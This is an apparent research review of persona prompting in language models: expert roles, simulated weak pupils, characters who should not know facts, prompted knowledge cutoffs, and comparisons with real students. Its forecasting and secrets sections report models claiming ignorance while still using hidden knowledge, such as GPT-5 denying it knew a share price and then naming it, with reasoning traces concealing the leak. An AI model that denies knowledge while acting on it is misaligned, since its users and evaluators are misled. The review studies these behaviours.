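The gain from the young child persona is hard to explain as simulation, because an accurately simulated child would do badly on doctoral-level chemistry. Basil and colleagues call it a quirk of that model. It may also be chance, since a study with dozens of comparisons between prompts will sometimes produce a p-value as low as the 0.005 found here. The gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash are harder to dismiss, because all five expert roles compared on MMLU-Pro improved its score. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains.

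Matching the expert to the question did not help either. The researchers compared experts in the question's own field, in a neighbouring field (a mathematician for a physics question) and in an unrelated one (an economist for a physics question). None scored significantly higher than the baseline on GPQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer as an expert from another field, declining an average of 10.56 times out of 25, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. These refusals earned no marks, but they may be good role-play, since a real economist might also decline a question about quantum mechanics.

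The baseline in these tests used the standard system prompt for GPQA, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The comparison therefore shows what an expert title adds when the prompt already calls the model intelligent, which may be less than it would add to a question with no system prompt.

### Three criteria for an expert role

A small average effect can hide several different failures. *Principled Personas* separates them by first defining three criteria for what a role should do.

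The first is expertise advantage, the score with an expert role minus the score with no role. It should be zero or higher, because an expert role should not lower the score, though it may not raise it if the model already performs as well as it can.

The second is robustness. The researchers gave the model an irrelevant detail, either one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and recorded the largest drop in score compared with giving it no role. A favourite colour has nothing to do with algebra, so it should not change the score.

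The third is fidelity, in a narrower sense than agreement with real people. It asks whether scores rise in the order that the roles imply, for example from "uneducated" through five levels of schooling to a graduate education. The measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 pairs are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. It measures only the order of the simulated levels, not whether they are realistic. A model that scored 90% as an uneducated person and 95% as a graduate, with the other levels in order between them, would have a perfect τ.

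The researchers tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions. Expert roles met the first criterion in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, but mostly because they had no effect. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with an expert chosen for each question, such as "expert in ancient history" instead of "expert in history". This raised its score in 37% of tasks and lowered it in none. Gemma-2-27B did worse with very specialised experts, which lowered its score in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many.

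Models did worst on robustness. Irrelevant details (names and colours) significantly changed performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the worst of twelve names will usually look bad by chance, but chance alone can't explain a drop of almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, though telling the model to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with 70 billion parameters or more.

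In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the order of the personas' education levels in 51% to 88% of tasks. In the Qwen models and the smaller models, it mostly did not. Across all models, giving the persona one more level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, one more degree of specialisation raised it by 0.8 points, and a closer match to the question's field raised it by 0.2 points. These effects are in the right direction but far too small for a persona to stand in for a person with that education.

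### Studies that report gains

Two studies from late 2026 are more favourable to expert prompts, though one has stronger evidence than the other. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, asked models to answer MMLU questions as an expert in the relevant subject. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The smallest Qwen3 scored about the same with the English expert prompt (75.4%) as without it (75.6%). The largest improved from 84.1% to 85.6% with the prompt, and from 83.4% to 85.2% on MMLU-Redux, a second version of the benchmark. Results for Llama and Mistral were mixed.

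Zhuang and colleagues argue that a role helps only if the model has an accurate idea of what such an expert knows, which a larger model is more likely to have. But the language of the prompt mattered about as much as the role. With the same expert instruction in Chinese, the largest Qwen3 scored 83.8% on MMLU, slightly below its score with no role, even though Qwen's training data includes a great deal of Chinese. Translating the instruction cancelled the gain, so part of the gain may come from the wording rather than the expertise it describes.

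In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much larger improvements, of up to 44 percentage points. They combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step, and ran seven benchmarks on 20 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. According to the paper, role prompts beat the better of two prompts without roles in about two-thirds of cases.

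This comparison favours the roles because, for each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of a role and its position in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o-mini with eight roles in three positions, so its result is the best of 24 attempts, while the baseline had only one. They ran no significance tests on individual results and advise readers not to treat small gains as proof that the method is better.

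The 44-point gain probably has little to do with expertise. It comes from Gemma3-12B on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices each. The model scored 23.2% without a role, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while the older and smaller Gemma2-9B scored 52%. The newer model could presumably do the algebra, so the program reading its replies probably failed to find the answers. A role prompt could then have raised the score a great deal by changing the format of the replies.

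Khan and colleagues also tried roles unrelated to the task. As a poet, GPT-4o-mini scored 20.1% on the algebra problems, about what guessing would give. As a politician, it scored 79.5%, slightly above the 78.7% it scored in its best expert role. Lack of expertise could explain the poet's low score, but a politician isn't an algebra expert either. The poet role may have led the model to write verse instead of the worked solution the test expects, while the politician role let it answer in ordinary prose.

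### Facts and graded answers in the same models

If a role changes how a model writes more than what it knows, the role could help with open-ended tasks but not with factual ones. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested both kinds of task on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

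On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a short label such as "You are a mathematician" and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. In the paper's full results for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 71.7% with no persona and 69.0% with matched expert personas.

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, and another model grades the responses from 1 to 10. The long expert descriptions raised scores in five categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, science and technology, and extracting information from text. The largest gain was 0.65 points, for extraction. Scores fell in coding, mathematics and the humanities. In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role it correctly answered 35/36, but in the role of a mathematician it miscounted the possible outcomes.

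Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with skills from post-training, such as tone and format, and harm the recall of facts learned in pre-training. The evidence for harm to recall is fairly consistent, but the evidence for the gains is weaker. Each category has only ten questions. Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning score rose from 7.3 to 7.7, with a margin of about half a point on each figure. Its average over all eight categories did not improve (7.56 without a role and 7.53 with matched experts). Llama's average rose from 7.23 to 7.46, while Mistral's fell from 8.74 to 7.16, with losses in every category. Hu and colleagues also put reasoning and mathematics in different groups, though both depend on correct logic.

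The paper's own method, PRISM, is designed to keep the gains and avoid the losses. The model writes answers with and without an expert role and judges which are better. The researchers then train a small add-on to reproduce the expert answers that won, along with a gate that switches the add-on off for questions where the role did not help. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench average rose to 7.76 and its MMLU score stayed at 71.7%. The experiment suggests that expert roles can improve answers, but only in some of the cases where people use them.

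*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with no role, with a general expert label, and with the most suitable of 38 detailed roles, which the researchers selected by two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them.

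The overall averages were almost the same, at 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the better method of choosing a role. But roles chosen this way raised the mark for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92, while lowering clarity from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, where the person may want a specialist's caution. They did worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, where the person mostly wants to understand the subject.

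Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a similar trade-off in newer models. They took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. The table shows how many percentage points the role added to or subtracted from the scores of five of the eight models. The other three were smaller versions of Qwen3.5, and their results were close to those of the largest version.

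| Model | Expert depth | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |

A program checked whether the models followed the instructions, so the losses in the last column do not depend on human judgement. Models given roles also added more details unsupported by the conversation, most often statistics and the names of people or institutions, largely because their answers were longer. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length.

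### What the grader contributes

A multiple-choice test gives credit only for the right answer. A grader of written answers can also reward structure, caution, technical vocabulary and detail, and a model can add all of these without knowing any more. This alone could explain why the two kinds of test disagree, even if every grader were fair.

Graders may also mistake an expert tone for expertise. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge might favour long, structured answers full of professional terms. They designed the role prompts to encourage specialist framing and terminology, so a higher mark for "expertise depth" partly shows that the model followed the prompt. But the judge can't simply have favoured everything that sounded expert, because it gave the same answers lower marks for clarity.

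Ji and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was from the same family as the models with the largest gains in depth, which might look like favouritism. The gain in depth remained when they had Gemini, GPT and Claude models regrade 200 pairs and when they adjusted for length. Three people who graded 100 pairs without knowing which answers were written in a role agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. However, they used the same checklists as the judge, so any bias in the checklists towards an expert manner would have affected their grades too.

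The judges agreed less about correctness. Roles appeared to improve or reduce accuracy depending on which company's model graded the answers. Accuracy grades from a model are therefore poor evidence of whether expert prompts improve factual knowledge.

Some of the extra depth is real. In one case that Ji and colleagues describe, a user wanted a way to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model's ordinary answer described a generic prediction method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model must already have had this information, but used it only when given the role. A multiple-choice test would hardly measure that difference, because the wording of the question already indicates which fact to look for.

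### Why the label adds so little accuracy

One explanation, which follows from the mixture formula, is that the default assistant already answers like an expert, so only a novice label can change its accuracy much. The Wharton results broadly fit this explanation, and Lu and colleagues' measurements inside chat models also show expert roles close to the default assistant. A direct test would give the same expert prompt to a base model and its post-trained version. If the explanation is right, the base model should gain more accuracy. But an expert-like default would at most make an expert label useless, which does not explain why a matched expert sometimes scores lower than no role.

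Distraction could explain those losses. A role adds another instruction, which can interfere with the others, as the broken word limits and missing closing phrases suggest. Irrelevant names and colours also lowered scores, and the long descriptions used by Hu and colleagues reduced MMLU scores more than the short labels did.

The clearest sign of distraction in that study comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had merely lost access to its knowledge should still have scored about 25% by guessing. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist persona, so they used a long description of a helpful assistant. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, so a prompt that pushed the model towards one letter could ruin its score without affecting its knowledge.

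Zhuang and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that longer prompts do more harm. They tried more detailed descriptions of the expert in seven subjects where a simple expert prompt had lowered Qwen3-4B's score. Most of the losses shrank, and a 7% loss in college physics disappeared. But they had chosen those subjects because the first results were bad, and unusually bad results tend to improve on a second attempt whatever the researcher changes.

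A third possibility is that expert labels do help, but by too little for most of these experiments to detect. Suppose a label changes whether the model is right on a fraction *d* of *n* questions, with nearly as many gains as losses. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then roughly √(*d*/*n*), and researchers usually need a difference of about two standard errors to call it significant. If *d* is 10%, the difference needed is about 4.5 percentage points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 1.3 points on the 2,410 questions used by Zheng and colleagues, and 0.5 points on the 14,042 questions of the full MMLU. Asking each question 25 times reduces the noise in the answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of questions.

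The Wharton tests could therefore have missed the 1.5-point gain that Zhuang and colleagues found for the largest Qwen3 and the smaller effects of specialisation reported in *Principled Personas*. The tests are good evidence against a large, general benefit from expert roles, but only weak evidence against a benefit of one or two points.

It is unclear whether the benefit grows as models improve. The gains in Qwen3 increased with size, and larger models in *Principled Personas* benefited more from experts chosen for each question, but Zheng and colleagues found no such trend. If stronger models already answer more like experts by default, labels should help them less. The newest models tested, all available by May 2026, are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen3.5 family. Ji and colleagues tested them on open-ended requests, so the results show how a role affects the depth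 of their answers and how closely they follow instructions, but not whether it improves their factual accuracy.

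## Tests of personas told to know less

The low-knowledge roles in the Wharton tests lowered some models' scores and left others unchanged. Other researchers have focused on such roles. Some tell a model to do badly at a task it normally does well. Others give it a character who has never heard of something, or who lives before it happened, and then check whether the answers fit what that character would know.

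### Pupils who are bad at mathematics

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Reverso. It uses GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that strong models nearly always solve. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the paper's illustration, a simulated weak pupil counts on her fingers, first gets eight for Shawna's age, corrects it to nine, and then answers that the father is 44.

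Each model answered as a middle-school pupil who was good at mathematics and as one who was bad at it. The description of the weak pupil listed four difficulties: careless errors, low confidence, trouble with mental arithmetic, and anxiety. The model also had to make realistic mistakes and add a comment naming the difficulty each mistake illustrated. The researchers wrote such detailed prompts because describing the pupil in one sentence as above or below average had made no difference in early trials.

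Seven models each answered 100 problems three times. In one variation, the prompt included a weak pupil's wrong answer to a different problem. In another, the model checked how well its answer fitted the role and then revised it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, for the basic weak-pupil prompt, the contrast score (explained below).

| Model | No role | Weak pupil | With an example | After revision | Contrast (1–3) |
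|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 2.1 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.7 |

OpenAI's o1 got 99% right regardless of the prompt, and GPT-4-turbo lost only 4.6 points in the weak role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 74% at first, then to 27% after it checked its answers against the role and revised them.

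The contrast score measures how different the two pupils seem. GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problem and rated the contrast in logic and manner from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). Its ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (r = 0.77). o1 scored 2.7, even though both of its pupils got nearly everything right. Its weak pupil hesitated and made mistakes, then corrected them before giving the final answer. The researchers suggest that training a model to reflect on its errors may produce these corrections. The contrast score alone would not reveal that the weak pupil was too accurate, because a hesitant manner can produce a high score even when every final answer is correct.

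Adding an example of a weak pupil's work lowered the scores of two models but raised Claude's from 74% to 93.3% and GPT-4o's from 79.3% to 88%. The increases suggest that models don't simply copy the quality of the work in the prompt, since the example contained a wrong answer. Giving the weak pupil a racial background also raised Claude's score, to between 88% and 89.7% depending on the background, perhaps because the extra description competed with the instruction to do badly.

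Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they were testing whether models follow instructions, not whether the simulated pupils were realistic. The prompt sets no target score, and the study has no data from real pupils. If a real pupil of this kind would solve 60% of the problems, Claude's 27% would be almost as far off as o1's 99%.

The models in Reverso are old, but newer ones given simpler prompts have the same difficulty. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.4% and 98.5% when playing fifth-graders on a reading test where real pupils averaged 68.7%.

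### Characters who should not know what comes next

A model playing a character partway through a novel only has to leave out later events, whereas a model playing a weak pupil has to make mistakes. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had models play 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments in their stories. Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, should not be able to say whom he will marry. The prompt told the model to mention nothing that happens after the chosen moment. GPT-4o followed this instruction on only 46% of questions about future events, and none of the usual prompting techniques got any model above 51%.

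The models had enough information to do better. Ahn and colleagues added a step in which the same model first identified the book and chapter a question was about. If the event was in the character's future, the prompt for the final answer included a warning that it had not happened yet. GPT-4o's score on these questions rose to 94.5%. It could place the event in time and obey a specific warning, but it often failed to do both at once while speaking as the character.

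In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) measured these abilities separately, using 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They first asked each character, yes or no, whether it had heard of something outside its world, such as a modern concept or a person from another story. In a separate run, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and an option to decline. GPT-4o correctly denied the knowledge 91.3% of the time but declined the factual question only 18.9% of the time. The figures were 86.9% and 45.2% for GPT-5.5, and 94.0% and 64.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

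Most of GPT-5.5's failures were not lucky guesses. In 519 cases, it denied knowing a person or character from another world but chose the correct fact about them in a quiz. When the researchers had it play that person or character and asked again, it answered correctly in 510 of those cases. However, the quiz format may exaggerate the problem, because a model given four plausible answers is prompted to pick one. The denials and quiz answers also came from separate runs, so no character contradicted itself within a conversation.

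A character that declined every question would get a perfect score on such a test. *Staying In Character* (2026) guards against this by mixing 1,944 questions that a character should decline with 2,442 that it should be able to answer. The wording of a response can also reveal what a character isn't supposed to know. In a retelling of *Toy Story* described in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), none of the toys was supposed to know about Buzz Lightyear yet, but the narrator gave away his name by writing that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear".

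### Secrets inside the prompt

The facts in these tests come from the model's training, so researchers can't remove them to see what the character would have said without them. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the secret in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a bystander who doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model can read the Spanish, but the character should not be able to say what it means.

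Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang calculated:

net use = share of replies naming this scene's fact − share naming the twin's fact

A model that is only guessing should name the twin's object or place about as often as the real one, so guesses cancel out in net use. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech out of earshot. When Zhang asked the models outside the role whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes. Yet the models leaked what was said just as much in the scenes they had judged correctly. One character revealed part of the speech while claiming not to understand it: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying."

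The secrets also affected what characters did. In a test of four of the open-weight models, characters had to choose between two places to search. They were 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to search a place when the hidden fact named it rather than the other place, although they had no way of knowing that fact.

Most of the newest commercial models did far better. In the main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of 1 point or less, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. They still passed on about 99% of what the character was allowed to know, so they weren't simply refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, reaching 26 points for languages the character didn't know when the prompt listed only the ones the character spoke. More reasoning cut this to 3 points.

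Whether a model withholds the secret can depend on unrelated details of the prompt. Reorganising the scene data alone raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, from 0 to 62 points. Combining four such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, though the other four commercial models stayed at 1 point or below. Leaving the secret out of the prompt was more dependable. When Zhang gave models only what the character could observe, the leaks stopped.

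### Forecasts by a model told to forget

Researchers cannot withhold information that a model learned in training, which makes it harder to test how well models predict the future. Waiting for real events takes months or years. Asking about past events is quicker, but the model may have read how they turned out. Some researchers therefore use a prompted knowledge cutoff, an instruction to answer as if nothing after a certain date were known.

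Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date works best when a question asks directly about something that has since changed. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time on facts, such as who was president, and about 70% of the time on the meanings of words that had changed. They did so only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For instance, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020. The question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the games until 2021, but the model has to ignore it to answer correctly. Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, with about 50% for OpenAI's o3 and 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

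Reasoning does not always help, though. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's success on indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brought up later events. Success rose to 66.4% when the model instead restated its cutoff in one sentence and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. (These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Asai and colleagues dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff and used a stricter definition of success.)

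A model that gives the expected old answer may still be using what it knows about later events. Forecasts offer a way to find out, because forbidden knowledge makes them more accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Some of the events had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, and the rest were settled after all of it had ended. The researchers graded each forecast with the Brier score:

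Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for something that happened scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the models were ignoring what they knew, they should have done about equally well on both groups of questions. The cutoff instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups.

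The later questions might have been harder for a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2022, because it has to predict further ahead to answer them. This could account for some of the remaining gap. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they could follow the news up to the time of each forecast.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this weakness. Events from the last three months of 2024 fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on questions about these events, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), even though GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about.

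The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. Reasoning models avoided mentioning events after the cutoff in 98.8% of cases, yet their advantage on the older questions was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067). The leak was occasionally obvious, as when Li and colleagues asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the application.

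In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what models claim to know with what they get right. They used 2,226 American financial facts, such as share prices and inflation figures, each with several possible values. Each value appeared in two options, once with a claim to already know the outcome and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome. When the prompt set the date to just before the event, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 said it didn't know what Intel's shares would cost a month later, then "predicted" the correct price of $55.51.

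The researchers had excluded or adjusted for facts that a model could get right by assuming nothing would change, so random guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5, given the same instruction, got 39% right on events after its training data ended, which means it was relying heavily on memory for earlier events.

Some of these denials may have little to do with the role. When GPT-5 was asked to recall the facts with no pretended date, it claimed to know only 38% of them, about half the share it could answer. The pretended date also affected models differently. The share of facts that Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know fell from 63% to zero, while DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 37% to 46%. Both models' accuracy barely changed.

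The surest way to keep later events out of a forecast is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of such models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. When the researchers used versions trained on later data to pick shares in the past, the portfolio's return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), an advantage that a real investor could not have had. But these models are small. When Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version of DatedGPT and two similar families, all of them scored close to chance on facts from before their cutoffs as well as after.

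### Products the persona has never heard of

Better accuracy on forecasts can reveal that a model is using knowledge the persona shouldn't have, but opinions have no right answers to check against. Companies use simulated customers to rate products, for example, and a rating of 5 out of 7 from a persona who has never heard of the product isn't obviously wrong. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) test opinions by comparing the rating of a real item with the rating of an invented one.

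The researchers began with obscure but real items in six fields: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. They used reference sources to label each item's record as favourable or unfavourable. They then invented names of a similar form to serve as twins for the real items. For example, the twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "psyllyer humb". They discarded 697 of the 1,158 candidate names because at least one model in the study answered that it recognised them. The remaining names were enough to give 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable items a twin each.

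Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rated the items on a scale from 1 to 7 in 145,560 trials. Each trial used a persona who knew little about the field, an expert persona, or no persona. In the main test, the prompt told the low-knowledge persona outright that it had never heard of the item. A persona that had never heard of psyllium husk or psyllyer humb should give both about the same rating.

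The personas claimed not to know the real items. In a separate check with 24 of these items, two of the models each answered 96 questions about whether the persona knew the item, and neither ever said yes. The personas' ratings were inconsistent with these denials. On average, they rated favourable real items 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). All five models showed the effect, and 72 of the 88 favourable items scored above their twins.

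For unfavourable items the average difference was close to zero (+0.08), which could suggest that bad news doesn't leak. But the average hid opposite results in different fields. Lee and colleagues used the following formulas to separate two possible influences, where *d*₊ is the average difference between real items and their twins for favourable items, and *d*₋ is the same for unfavourable ones:

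*F* = (*d*₊ + *d*₋) / 2

*S* = (*d*₊ − *d*₋) / 2

If a persona favours anything that seems familiar, good and bad items should both rise above their twins, which increases *F*. If it responds to the facts, good items should rise and bad ones should fall, which increases *S*. For household chemicals, *d*₊ was +0.285 and *d*₋ was −0.565. This gives:

*F* = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

*S* = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425

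The ratings of household chemicals therefore mostly followed the facts. Personas who had supposedly never heard of a hazardous chemical rated it less safe than an invented one. The pattern reversed for brands, with *F* at +0.568 and *S* at −0.063, so a real company did better than an invented one even if its record was bad. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since the chemicals question asked directly about safety, while the brands question asked how likely the persona was to buy from the company. But the field and the question changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The formulas also assume that familiarity helps good and bad items equally, and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects.

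These differences are small. An expert persona allowed to use its knowledge rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones, so the instruction to be ignorant removed most of that knowledge's influence on the ratings. The remaining influence could still change the order of two products with similar ratings.

The method's main weakness is that the twins are imperfect. A real person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to psyllyer humb, because "husk" is an ordinary word that suggests a plant and "humb" is not a word. The researchers have no ratings from such people, so they can't say how much of the 0.32 points is leakage and how much is a reasonable guess from the name. The names clearly contain some hints, because with no persona, models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, though both sets were invented.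 But a preference for real-sounding names would not explain why hazardous chemicals scored below their twins, so the result for chemicals is stronger evidence of leaked knowledge than the overall average.

### Lower scores, withheld facts and unaffected answers

A model can lower its score without losing any knowledge by giving enough wrong answers. Knowing the right answers makes this easier because the model can choose which questions to miss. The drop in Claude's score after it reviewed its own work is therefore not evidence that the role made it less capable.

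Withholding a fact takes more judgement, because the model has to identify the fact as off limits and keep it out of the reply. Developers can help by adding a step that checks the date of an event or by removing secrets from the prompt.

The strictest requirement is that the fact should have no influence at all. In symbols, the model's answers should satisfy:

p(answer | role, model knows the fact) = p(answer | role, model doesn't know it)

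A persona can withhold a fact perfectly and still fail this test, as GPT-5 did when it denied knowing Intel's share price and then picked it. The test is difficult to run because researchers rarely have a version of the model that doesn't know the fact. Lee and colleagues replaced the item with an invented one, and Li and colleagues used events from after training. Both substitutes differ from the original in other ways, which is why the hints in names and the difficulty of questions matter so much. Zhang could change just the secret, but only because it was in the prompt, so the newest models' good results on that test may not carry over to knowledge from training.

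A character in a game may only have to keep a secret. But when a model forecasts past events or answers a survey as simulated customers, the results are misleading if knowledge the persona shouldn't have influences the answers at all, even if no answer mentions it.

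## Comparisons with real learners and children

Researchers have checked simulated learners against records of what real learners get right and wrong, collected by exam boards, learning websites and child psychologists.

### Item response theory

A score of 60% on a hard test shows more ability than 60% on an easy one, so a fair comparison needs a scale that accounts for the questions. Item response theory supplies one. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question (or item) a difficulty, both measured in the same units. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

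P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. A learner of ability 0 therefore has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty +1.

On a test with one easy item and one hard item, this learner gets 0.73 + 0.27 = 1 item right on average. A simulator that is right half the time on each item has the same expected score but the wrong pattern of successes. A test designer who relied on it would conclude that the items were equally hard, although the real learner's odds of success are more than seven times higher on the easy one.

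Researchers can estimate an item's difficulty from the share *p* of pupils who answer it correctly, using the approximation ln((1 − *p*) / *p*). An item that 73% of pupils solve has a difficulty of about −1.

### Pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* uses the Rasch model to estimate each language model's ability from its answers to 489 multiple-choice questions from the US national school assessment, 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading. It then converts each estimate to a percentile among real pupils of the same grade.

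When given no role, the stronger models did better than almost every pupil. Telling the models to answer as an average pupil of the grade had effects that varied widely between models. The table shows the percentiles for fourth-grade questions.

| Model | Mathematics, no role | Mathematics, as a fourth-grader | Reading, no role | Reading, as a fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
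| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 | 75.3 | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

The role hardly affected o3-mini. Qwen2.5-7B's reading score fell almost to the level of random guessing, about the 4th percentile. GPT-3.5-turbo came close to the average fourth-grader in mathematics, but dropped to the 11.7th percentile when playing an eighth-grader. LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, was no more reliable than the general models.

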